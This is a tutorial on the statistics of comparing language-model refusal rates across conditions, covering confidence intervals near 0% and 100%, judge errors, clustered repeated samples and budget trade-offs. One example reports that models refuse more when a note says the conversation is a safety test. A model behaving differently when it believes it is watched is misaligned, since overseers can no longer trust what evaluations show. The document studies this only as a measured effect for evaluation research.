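# Statistical power and clustered errors when comparing refusal rates between conditions

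## What is being compared, and what does it mean to detect a difference?

Language models decline some requests. A refusal can be a flat "I can't help with that" or a safer substitute for what the user wanted, and the refusal rate is the share of responses that an evaluator labels as refusals. A high rate is usually desirable for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. Many deployed systems also give the model a profile of the user, either as a short text or as memory from earlier conversations, so it matters in practice whether a profile changes refusal. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) compared refusals with and without a user's disclosure of a mental health condition.

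An evaluator sends the same prompts to the model under two or more conditions, such as with and without a profile, and compares the refusal rates. The rates will rarely be identical even if the profile does nothing, so the evaluator needs a way to distinguish an effect of the profile from chance.

### The data

The raw data form a long table with one row per response.

| Prompt | Profile | Condition | Sample | Label |
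|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no profile | 1 | answer |
| 1 | A | profile | 1 | refusal |
| 2 | none | no profile | 1 | answer |
| 2 | A | profile | 1 | answer |

The profile and condition columns are separate because a study may have twenty profiles in its "profile" condition, although the columns look redundant here. The sample number distinguishes repeated responses to the same prompt in the same condition. Most models choose their words partly at random, so that prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next, and an evaluator may want several responses to see how often that happens.

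Published studies compare more conditions. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 models to classify texts while adopting one of 15 personas, or none, with nine wordings of the instruction. For one of their three tasks, each model received 30,000 inputs, made from 3,000 texts in ten variations each. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, put a note before each request and varied what it said about whether anyone was monitoring or testing the model. They collected 47,880 responses from 399 original prompts, which four models received in six languages under five notes.

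So the number of rows is a poor guide to the amount of independent evidence. Most of what follows depends on knowing which rows share a prompt or a profile, and an analyst who keeps only the final percentages loses that information.

### A running example

Suppose an evaluator has 400 borderline prompts, requests that a cautious model might refuse and a more permissive one might answer. The model receives each prompt once without a profile and once with one particular profile, which makes 800 rows. It refuses 48 prompts without the profile (12%) and 60 with it (15%). Matching the two responses to each prompt gives these counts:

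| | Refusal with profile | Answer with profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without profile | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Answer without profile | 20 | 332 | 352 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The gap is 3 percentage points, the absolute difference between the two rates, which is a 25% increase relative to the original 12%. The profile made no visible difference on 372 of the 400 prompts. The whole gap comes from the other 28, of which the model refused 20 only with the profile and 8 only without it.

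The 3-point gap is in the data, but a similar gap might not appear if the evaluator repeated the exercise. That depends on how much the result could have varied by chance and on what "repeating the exercise" means.

### Standard errors, p-values and power

If the evaluator ran the whole study many times, each run would give a slightly different gap. The standard error is how far chance alone typically moves an estimate from the true gap. In practice, the evaluator runs the study once and estimates the standard error from the variation within that run.

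A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, the formula Miller (2024) gives for model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If many studies computed their intervals this way and their assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading this as a 95% chance that one particular interval contains the true value.

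The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the data if the profile has no effect and the other assumptions of the analysis hold. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, and "detecting a difference" usually means only this. Because the calculation assumes that the profile has no effect, it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. A p-value of 0.05 therefore does not mean that there is a 5% chance the profile has no effect.

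Greenland and colleagues give an example that fits a 3-point gap. Two studies both observe a difference of 3, but the standard error is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, and the confidence intervals, in percentage points, run from −0.9 to 6.9 and from 1.0 to 5.0. The estimated effect is the same in both studies, but only the second result is significant. A reader who knows only that refusal rose from 12% to 15% therefore cannot tell which case applies.

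A significance test can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a significant result when the profile has no effect, and a 0.05 threshold limits the false positive rate to 5% if the test's assumptions hold. A false negative is a non-significant result when the profile does have an effect. The false negative rate depends on the size of the effect, so an evaluator can only state it for a particular size. Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when the true difference is that size. If the true gap is 3 percentage points, a study has about 32% power with a standard error of 2 points and about 85% with a standard error of 1 point.

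The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. Under Miller's formula, with the usual 5% threshold, it equals about 2.8 standard errors, which is 5.6 points for the less precise study and 2.8 for the more precise one. The name is a little misleading, because any observed gap above 1.96 standard errors is significant, even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. The minimum is set higher than 1.96 because a true gap of exactly that size would produce an observed gap too small to be significant about half the time.

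Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, both will be significant only 64% of the time, and in 32% of cases one will be significant and the other will not. So even with 80% power, two evaluators can seem to contradict each other about a profile without either having made a mistake.

### Which prompts, and which users?

A standard error describes what would happen if someone repeated the study, but a repetition can keep the same prompts or draw new ones. It can also keep the profile or replace it. The evaluator in the running example might want to make any of these claims:

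- This profile raises refusal on these 400 prompts.
- This profile raises refusal on borderline prompts of this kind.
- Users of this kind meet more refusals on borderline prompts.

For each prompt and profile, let *d* be the probability of refusal with the profile minus the probability without it. The claim about these prompts concerns the average of *d* over the 400 prompts, with the profile fixed. The claim about similar prompts concerns the average over a larger population from which the 400 came. The claim about users concerns the average over a population of profiles as well. The best estimate may be 3 points for all three claims, but the error bars differ.

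If the prompts are fixed, only the model's responses vary by chance. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) applies this reasoning to test problems in general: a repeat would use the same problems, so the differences between them are not sampling noise. Treating the prompts as fixed is right for auditing a fixed collection of items or comparing two systems on a published test. Most evaluators, however, want to generalize beyond the prompts they tested. Miller treats the questions as draws from a larger, unseen population, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls a "question universe". The selection of prompts is then also a source of chance variation. Perhaps the 400 prompts contain unusually many on which this profile matters, and another 400 would show a gap of 1 point.

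Whether a difference is significant can depend on whether we are comparing accuracy on the questions in a benchmark or on the wider set of similar questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the two. Its intervals are larger for the wider set, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows that the way data are grouped can greatly change the uncertainty of a comparison, even though the average difference between two models stays the same. The paper uses results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, covering 57 subjects with 100 questions each and 100 wordings of the prompt. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every combination of question and wording as a separate unit, the intervals were so narrow that each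 model had its own clear rank, but they point out that this supports a conclusion about that evaluation set only. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. Treating the wordings as the sample brought back nearly the same clear ranking, even after they cut the wordings to 57 to match the number of subjects. Generalizing to new subjects therefore added much more uncertainty than generalizing to new wordings. For refusal, we can't know in advance whether the effect of a profile varies more between prompts or between profiles. Finding out requires data with many of both.

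The running example has only one profile, so its 800 responses contain no information about how much profiles differ from each other. We therefore can't use them to calculate an error bar for the claim about users. They can support a claim about this profile, on these prompts or on prompts like them. The claim that "users who mention X get more refusals" is easily mistaken for the same finding, but it needs evidence from multiple profiles.

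### Percentage points and odds ratios

Studies also report gaps on different scales. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of answers, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. In the running example, the odds rise from 48/352 (0.136) to 60/340 (0.176), so the odds ratio is about 1.29. A ratio of 1 would mean no change.

When baseline rates differ, the two scales can rank effects in opposite orders. Garg and colleagues give a clear case. They measured how often the model Gemma-3-27B refused prompts in Kannada, first with no special note and then with a note stating that the conversation was a safety evaluation. The odds ratios here follow from their refusal rates:

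| Prompts | No note | Safety-test note | Change in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 93.0% | 98.0% | +5.0 | 3.7 |
| Benign | 14.5% | 25.5% | +11.0 | 2.0 |

The note had more than twice as much effect on benign prompts as on harmful ones when measured in percentage points, but more effect on harmful prompts when measured in odds. The scales disagree because refusal of harmful prompts started at 93% and could rise by only 7 points. The note removed most of the remaining answers, which is a large change in odds. Averaged over all the models and languages that Garg and colleagues tested, refusal rose by 13.8 points on harmful prompts and 3.9 on benign ones, and the odds ratio was also larger for harmful prompts. Their conclusion that the note acts mainly on harmful prompts therefore holds on both scales for the average, but only on the odds scale for this model in Kannada.

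Whether an effect differs between groups can depend on the scale used to measure it, for refusal rates as for other outcomes. In a worked example in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, one group goes from 5 to 10 and another from 15 to 20, so the differences are equal but the ratios are 2 and 1.33. *Quantifying and reducing inequity in average treatment effect estimation* notes that if baseline risk varies across groups, a treatment's effect must vary on at least one scale, unless it has no effect in any group. The claim that "the profile matters more for medical prompts than for legal ones" is therefore incomplete without a scale.

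Percentage points are the better default for comparing refusal rates because a 3-point increase always means 3 more refusals per 100 requests. An odds ratio can't be converted into a number of refusals without the baseline rate. Doubling the odds raises a refusal rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 50% to about 67%.

### Errors in the labels

The running example and every calculation that uses it assume that all 800 labels are correct. Real labels come mostly from automatic judges, which make mistakes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often two automatic methods agreed with the human consensus on responses to 450 prompts, a mix of unsafe requests and harmless requests that resemble them. One widely used classifier agreed 96.3% of the time, and a search for stock refusal phrases agreed 90.0% of the time.

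The effect of such errors depends on whether the judge makes them at the same rates in both conditions. Let *r* be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that the judge catches, and *f* the share of answers that it mistakes for refusals. The measured refusal rate is then, on average, *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation for judges of correctness. If *s* and *f* are the same in both conditions, the measured gap is, on average, the true gap times (*s* − *f*), so the errors shrink the gap but do not reverse it if the judge is better than chance (*s* > *f*).

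Errors that differ between conditions are much worse. Suppose the model refuses 48 prompts in both conditions, but the judge mistakes 12 of the 352 answers in the profile condition for refusals, perhaps because the profile makes the model more hesitant in tone. The evaluator counts 48 and 60 refusals, as in the running example, even though the profile has not changed any. Ten times as many prompts would give the same false 3-point difference with a smaller standard error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case from a comparison of two models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval from −17.3 to −7.9.

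Garg and colleagues hid the model, the language and the note from their judge, which removes one source of uneven errors. But a judge that sees only the prompt and the response can still react to a difference in style. When Garg and colleagues relabelled a subset of responses with a second judge, their estimates of the notes' effects changed by up to 2.5 points, nearly the size of the gap in the running example.

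## How uncertain is a single refusal rate?

The running example has two refusal rates, 12% without the profile and 15% with it. The precision of each depends on the number of prompts and the rate itself.

### The binomial standard error

Score each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0. Let *p* be the true refusal rate, meaning the probability of a refusal when the evaluator draws a prompt at random and asks it once. A single score then lies 1 − *p* above the average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

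*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of refusals in *n* prompts has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). The refusal rate is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The true rate, *p*, is unknown, so the evaluator substitutes the observed rate, *p̂*. For a refusal rate of 12% on 400 prompts, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/400) = 0.0162, or 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 8.8% to 15.2%. For the 15% rate with the profile, the standard error is 1.8 points and the interval runs from 11.5% to 18.5%.

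Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. The standard error also shrinks as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. With 400 prompts, it is 2.5 percentage points at a rate of 50% and 0.5 points at a rate of 1%, though 0.5 points is half of the rate itself.

The derivation treats the prompts as random draws, so the standard error is usually too large for a claim about these 400 prompts alone. The derivation also assumes the scores are independent, which fails if some prompts are paraphrases of others or if the 400 responses include repeated samples.

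Finally, the formula applies only to scores of exactly 0 or 1. If a judge can award 0.5 for a partial refusal, the scores vary less than the formula implies, and the evaluator should calculate the variance directly from the scores. Miller notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the binomial formula for fractional scores too, which tends to make error bars too wide.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

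The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well for a refusal rate of 12% in a sample of 400, but poorly for rates near 0% or 100%. Many refusal rates are close to these extremes because developers want models to refuse almost no benign requests and almost all harmful ones.

Suppose the model refuses 2 of 400 benign prompts, or 0.5%. The standard error is 0.35 points and the interval runs from −0.2% to 1.2%, but a refusal rate can't be negative. With 400 prompts, the lower bound is negative whenever the model refuses one, two or three of them. The problem is worse with zero refusals, because the standard error is then 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never refuses such prompts. A model with a true refusal rate of 0.5% has about a 13% chance of refusing none of the 400.

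The problem comes from calculating the standard error at the observed rate. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, calculates it at each candidate rate instead. It contains every *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that *p* itself implies. Take zero refusals in 400. If the true rate were 0.5%, the standard error would be 0.35 points and the observed 0% would be 1.4 standard errors away, so 0.5% stays in the interval. If the true rate were 2%, the observed 0% would be 2.9 standard errors away, so 2% drops out. Solving for the two boundary values gives the formula that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, derive, here slightly rearranged:

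[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The terms with *z*² move the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep its width above zero. For 2 refusals in 400, the Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 1.8%. For 0 refusals in 400, it runs from 0 to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or 0.95%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't use the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the refusal rate at which the probability of a count no higher than the observed one is exactly 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the probability of a count no lower than the observed one is exactly 2.5%. If the model refuses each prompt with probability *p*, the probability of no refusals in 400 prompts is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives an upper limit of 0.92%. The method guarantees that at least 95% of intervals contain the true rate,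 whatever that rate is. But its intervals are usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing the evaluator's beliefs about *p* before seeing the data. If the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after *x* refusals in *n* prompts the updated beliefs follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *x* and 1 + *n* − *x*. Given that prior, the interval between the distribution's 2.5% and 97.5% points has a 95% probability of containing *p*. An ordinary confidence interval can't be interpreted this way. For zero refusals in 400 prompts, the Bayesian interval runs from 0.006% to 0.92%. Its lower limit is above zero only because the method cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end. An evaluator who has seen no refusals would do better to cut all 5% from the top, which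 gives an interval from 0% to 0.74%.

The uniform prior is questionable here, since few people think a refusal rate of 80% on benign prompts is as likely as one of 1%. But it is equivalent to adding two responses, one refusal and one answer, so it matters little with 400 prompts and much more with 10.

For zero refusals there is also a shortcut, the rule of three. It asks for the rate at which seeing no refusals would have a probability of 5%:

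(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the upper limit *p* is approximately 3/*n*, or 0.75% with 400 prompts.

| Method | 95% limits for 0 refusals in 400 |
|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.92% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.006% to 0.92% |
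| Rule of three | up to 0.75% |

The rule of three gives a lower figure mainly because it is one-sided. It applies the whole 5% error allowance to the upper limit, while the other methods apply half of it to a lower limit, which is unnecessary when there are no refusals. For practical purposes, all the methods except the first lead to the same conclusion, that a rate somewhat below 1% is still possible. On a service that receives a million such requests, a rate of 0.75% would mean 7,500 refusals. To lower the limit to 0.1%, an evaluator would need 3,000 prompts with no refusals. The same limits apply in reverse to a model that refuses 400 out of 400 harmful prompts, so by the rule of three its true refusal rate could be as low as 99.25%.

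### How many prompts does the usual formula need?

Miller recommends the usual formula for evaluations with many questions because, under the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, even though each score is only 0 or 1. Bowyer and colleagues reply that many evaluations are too small for this approximation. Specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of items, and authors often split large tests into small subtasks.

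They tested the methods on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger for smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also fell short. The Wilson and beta intervals came close to their stated level at all four sizes.

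The drop from 95% to 92.5% understates the problem at low refusal rates, because it is an average over all true rates, and most of those were far from 0% and 100%. Refusal rates on benign prompts are not spread out like that. The binomial distribution gives the figures for a particular rate directly. With 400 prompts, the usual interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time if that rate is 12%, but only 86% of the time if it is 0.5%, mostly because some samples contain no refusals. The Wilson interval still contains the true rate 95% of the time in the second case. The expected number of refusals (48 in the first case, 2 in the second) is therefore a better guide than the number of prompts to whether a sample is large enough.

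Splitting the data causes the same problem. Suppose the 400 prompts in the running example cover 16 policy areas with 25 prompts each, and the model refuses 3 of the 25 in one area. The rate is again 12%, but the usual interval runs from −0.7% to 24.7% and the Wilson interval from 4.2% to 30.0%. So a table of refusal rates by policy area could need the Wilson interval in every row, even if the total does not.

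The two sides disagree less than the second paper's title suggests. Miller limits the recommendation to large numbers of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well with thousands. Neither side recommends the bootstrap for a simple rate, since Miller considers it unnecessary in large evaluations and Bowyer and colleagues consider it unreliable in small ones. That leaves the range in between, where Bowyer and colleagues deliberately decline to name a threshold. They seem right that, for refusal rates, there is little reason to start with the usual formula and then worry about whether it applies, because the Wilson and beta intervals take only a line or two of code, do no worse in large samples and do much better in small ones.

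### Comparing two rates as if the prompts were different

Often a reader has only two published percentages and the number of prompts behind each. The simplest way to compare them is to treat the two sets of responses as independent, as if the evaluator had used different prompts in each condition. The variance of the difference is then the sum of the two variances, so the standard errors combine like this:

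standard error of the difference = √(1.62² + 1.79²) = 2.4 points

In the running example, the 95% interval for the 3-point gap runs from −1.7 to 7.7 points, and the p-value is about 0.21. The interval includes both zero and a rise of 7 points, which would matter a great deal to users, so this analysis doesn't establish whether the profile has any effect. If the true gap were 3 points, a study with this standard error would have only about a 24% chance of finding a significant difference.

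This result does not depend on the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual interval for a difference also contains the true difference too rarely in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian alternative. The evaluator draws many values from each condition's beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences. For 48 and 60 refusals in 400, the interval runs from about −1.8 to 7.7 points, nearly the same as before.

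The same draws give a probability of about 89% that the refusal rate is higher with the profile. That sounds more encouraging than a p-value of 0.21, but it comes from the same data. The two uniform priors give no special weight to the profile having no effect, so the calculation assumes that there is some difference and estimates only its direction.

The evaluator in the running example used the same prompts in both conditions, and an interval for paired differences can make use of this. A reader who has only the two percentages can do no better than the unpaired interval.

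### What do published error bars cover?

People reading error bars most often confuse one standard error with a 95% interval. A bar of plus or minus one standard error contains the true value only about 68% of the time. For the 12% refusal rate, that bar runs from 10.4% to 13.6%, while the 95% interval runs from 8.8% to 15.2%. Arawjo argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that readers treat the shorter bars as near-certain limits, and observes that AI companies mostly plot standard errors, often without a clear label.

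Readers also tend to check whether two error bars overlap. If two equally long bars of one standard error just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, which is far from significant. Arawjo notes that if two 95% bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.006. Two 95% intervals can therefore overlap a little when the difference is significant. An interval for the difference avoids misreading either kind of bar.

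Refusal rates appear regularly in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes these refusal rates on benign prompts, which cover 16 policy areas and seven languages:

| Model | Refusals on Claude.ai (%) | Refusals on the API (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.34 ± 0.06 | 0 |
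| Fable 5 | 0.59 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Opus 5 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.54 ± 0.10 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |

Claude.ai is Anthropic's chat service, which adds standing instructions to the model. The API figures are for the model alone, accessed through Anthropic's programming interface for developers. The caption does not explain the ± figures or give the number of prompts, and whether one of the differences is significant depends on what ± means. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.13 points less often than Opus 5. Assuming the two rates are independent, the combined ± figure is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10 points. If the ± figures are 95% limits, the interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.23 points and excludes zero. If they are standard errors, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.33 points and includes zero. The 0.25-point difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 is significant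 on either reading.

The card also has both of the problems that the usual formula causes near 0% and 100%. In its child safety results, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.90% ± 0.15% of harmful requests, a range that extends past 100%. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no error bar, although they are uncertain too. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as having the lowest rate of such refusals both on the API and on Claude.ai. On the API, the rates are 0% for Fable 5.1 and 0.01% for Fable 5. If the test had 10,000 prompts, the rule of three would put the upper limit for Fable 5.1 at 0.03%, and the data could not show which model refuses less.

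## Do repeated answers to the same prompt count as more data?

Suppose the evaluator in the running example runs each of the 400 prompts five times in each condition instead of once. This gives 4,000 responses instead of 800 and makes the results more precise. Running 2,000 different prompts once in each condition would also give 4,000 responses, but it would improve precision more, because five responses to one prompt show nothing about how the model treats other prompts.

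### Two sources of variation in a refusal rate

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model refuses prompt *i* when asked once. Labels vary partly because *pᵢ* differs between prompts and partly because the model can respond differently to the same prompt. By the law of total variance, which Miller applies to test scores, the two parts add up:

variance of one label = Var(*pᵢ*) + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

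The first term is the variation between prompts. The second is the sampling noise, which is each prompt's binomial variance averaged over the prompts. If *p* is the overall refusal rate, the first term equals the average of *pᵢ*² minus *p*², and the second equals *p* minus the average of *pᵢ*². Their sum is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*), as before.

A refusal rate of 12% therefore fixes the total variance at 0.1056, but not how much of it comes from differences between prompts and how much from sampling noise. If the model always refuses the same 48 prompts and never refuses the other 352, all of the variance comes from differences between prompts. If it refuses every prompt 12% of the time, all of the variance is sampling noise. A second run would tell these cases apart. Two responses to prompt *i* disagree with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), so the share of prompts on which two runs disagree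 is, on average, twice the sampling noise, or 0% in the first case and 21% in the second.

With K responses per prompt, the evaluator averages them into one score for each prompt. If the responses are independent, this divides the sampling noise by K but does nothing to the differences between prompts:

variance of the refusal rate = (Var(*pᵢ*) + sampling noise/K)/*n*

If sampling noise contributes 0.025 to the variance in each condition of the running example, two runs of the same condition would disagree on 5% of prompts, or 20 of the 400. In the condition without the profile, where the refusal rate is 12%, the other 0.0806 of the variance comes from differences between prompts. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of one would therefore reduce the standard error of that rate only from 1.62 to 1.46 percentage points.

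We can check whether 5% is realistic against data from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025). Larsen gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, five times each at several temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). At temperature 1, the five responses received different labels on 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. Two responses have fewer chances to disagree than five, and these figures imply that two would disagree on roughly 6% to 12% of prompts. Larsen also counted partial compliance as a separate label, so disagreement on refusal alone would be lower.

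Sampling noise also depends on which prompts are chosen. Larsen called a prompt unstable if its most common label covered less than 80% of the responses. By that standard, 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A set of borderline prompts could easily have more sampling noise than the running example assumes.

### The same split for a difference

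To compare two conditions, take the share of refusals with the profile minus the share without it, separately for each prompt. On average this equals *d*, the profile's effect on that prompt. If the model is equally likely to refuse a prompt in both conditions, that prompt's *d* is zero, whether the model refuses it often or rarely. What remains is

variance of the gap = (effect heterogeneity + sampling noise of both conditions/K)/*n*

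Effect heterogeneity is the variance of *d* between prompts. Sampling noise from the two conditions adds up because the model generates their responses separately, so random variation in one condition does not cancel random variation in the other.

In the running example with K = 1, the difference is 1 for 20 prompts, −1 for 8 and 0 for the other 372. The average is 0.03 and the average square is 0.07, so the variance is 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691. Under the assumption above, sampling noise accounts for 0.05 of this, which leaves 0.0191 for effect heterogeneity. The heterogeneity would be this large if, for example, the profile raised the probability of refusal by two-thirds on 18 prompts and did nothing on the other 382. We can't confirm this split between noise and heterogeneity from the original 800 responses, because they include only one response per prompt and condition.

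Sampling noise makes up 24% of the variance of the 12% refusal rate but 72% of the variance of the gap between conditions, so repeated samples are much more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring one rate. With K = 5, the gap's variance per prompt falls from 0.0691 to 0.0191 + 0.05/5 = 0.0291, and its standard error from 1.31 to 0.85 points.

If the claim is about borderline prompts in general, more repeats cannot bring that standard error below 0.69 points, the part due to effect heterogeneity. If the claim is only about these 400 prompts, the heterogeneity term drops out, and the standard error is 1.12 points with K = 1 and 0.50 with K = 5. Enough repeats would bring it close to zero.

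### Why pooling makes error bars too small

A common mistake is to treat all *n* × K responses as independent. With K = 5, an evaluator might pair responses across the two conditions by order, first with first and second with second, and count 2,000 pairs. The standard error would then appear to be √(0.0691/2,000), or 0.59 points, when it should be 0.85. Pooling divides the whole variance by K, including the variation in the effect across prompts, which repeats do not reduce.

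Pooling repeated answers produces false positives. Suppose a profile raises refusal on some prompts and lowers it on others, with an average effect of zero and the same variance components as before. A pooled test at the 5% threshold would find a significant effect about 18% of the time with K = 5 and 43% of the time with K = 20. An evaluator could make a significant result more likely just by rerunning the same prompts.

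For a single refusal rate of 12%, the pooled standard error with K = 5 is 0.73 points, half the correct 1.46. An evaluator who pools the responses and also treats the two conditions as unrelated gets a standard error of 1.08 points for the gap, which is too large. Here, treating the conditions as unrelated inflates the standard error more than pooling shrinks it, but that wouldn't be true for every K.

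Miller recommends averaging the K labels for each prompt, then calculating the standard error from those averages. A comparison between conditions uses 400 differences, one per prompt, no matter how many responses each prompt has.

Some benchmarks instead rerun the whole test several times and report how much the total score varies. This variation reflects only sampling noise, so it measures the uncertainty correctly for a fixed set of prompts but understates it for conclusions beyond that set. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed a leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals included only the variation between reruns, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also included variation from the choice of tasks and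 of the software that runs the models, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Even when repeated answers are averaged correctly, some sources of error are left out. Messing had language models judge matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and calculated the usual 95% intervals from one judge and one wording of the instructions. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of these intervals contained the average over three judges and five wordings. The usual calculation leaves out variation between judges and between wordings, and collecting more responses with the same judge and wording does not correct this. On a set of 141 safety prompts, disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for 44% of the total variance.

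### How many responses per prompt?

If new prompts cost nothing extra, the best choice is to ask each one once. The table gives the standard error of the gap in percentage points, using the assumed components:

| K | Total responses | Same 400 prompts, K times per condition | New prompts, once per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
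| 10 | 8,000 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 16,000 | 0.73 | 0.29 |

Adding new prompts improves precision more than repeating existing ones at every sample size, because new prompts reduce both components of the variance. The gains from repeats also shrink quickly. Going from 10 to 20 responses per prompt requires another 8,000 responses and improves precision by only 0.05 points.

But good prompts are often expensive. Someone has to write them, check that they are really borderline and remove near-duplicates. Suppose that one prompt costs *c* times as much as one labelled response. With two conditions, each prompt then costs *c* + 2K in total, measured in responses, so a budget of *B* pays for *n* = *B*/(*c* + 2K) prompts. Let *H* be the effect heterogeneity and *S* the sampling noise of both conditions together. The variance of the gap is

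(*H* + *S*/K)(*c* + 2K)/*B* = (*Hc* + 2*S* + 2*H*K + *Sc*/K)/*B*

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when

K = √(*Sc*/(2*H*))

If *c* is zero, only the growing term remains, so K should be as small as possible, which is 1. If a prompt costs $1 and a labelled response 5 cents, *c* is 20 and the best K is √(0.05 × 20/0.0382), or about 5. A budget of $600 would then buy any of these designs:

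- 545 prompts asked once in each condition, with a standard error of 1.13 points
- 400 prompts asked five times, with a standard error of 0.85 points
- 300 prompts asked ten times, with a standard error of 0.90 points

The exact K matters little near the optimum, which helps because the components are only estimates. Under the same assumptions, asking each prompt twice is better than asking once when a prompt costs more than about 1.5 times as much as a response. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) traces such cost-based rules to generalizability theory, a branch of measurement research, and notes that their predictions are sensitive to the data used to estimate the components.

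An evaluator with a fixed collection of prompts can spend leftover money on repeats, but that isn't always the best use of it. In simulated budgets for 200 MMLU questions, Messing found that asking each question three times with the same wording wasted two-thirds of the calls. Once the questions had run out, varying the wording reduced the error further.

Paraphrases are not a substitute for new prompts, however. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined a maths test made of variations on a smaller set of source problems. The standard error for 100 problems was 2.6 points if each came from a different source, and 9.1 points if they were ten variations on each of ten sources.

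The number of repeats can vary by prompt. For a fixed set of questions, *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends Neyman allocation, which gives each question a number of repeats proportional to the standard deviation of its responses. A prompt that the model refuses half the time needs many repeats, while one that it always refuses needs no more. The standard deviations are unknown, so the evaluator first estimates them from a few responses to each question. For refusals, this initial sample can't be too small. If the model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, two responses will have the same label 68% of the time, and the method would then assign that prompt no further repeats.

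### Why not lower the temperature?

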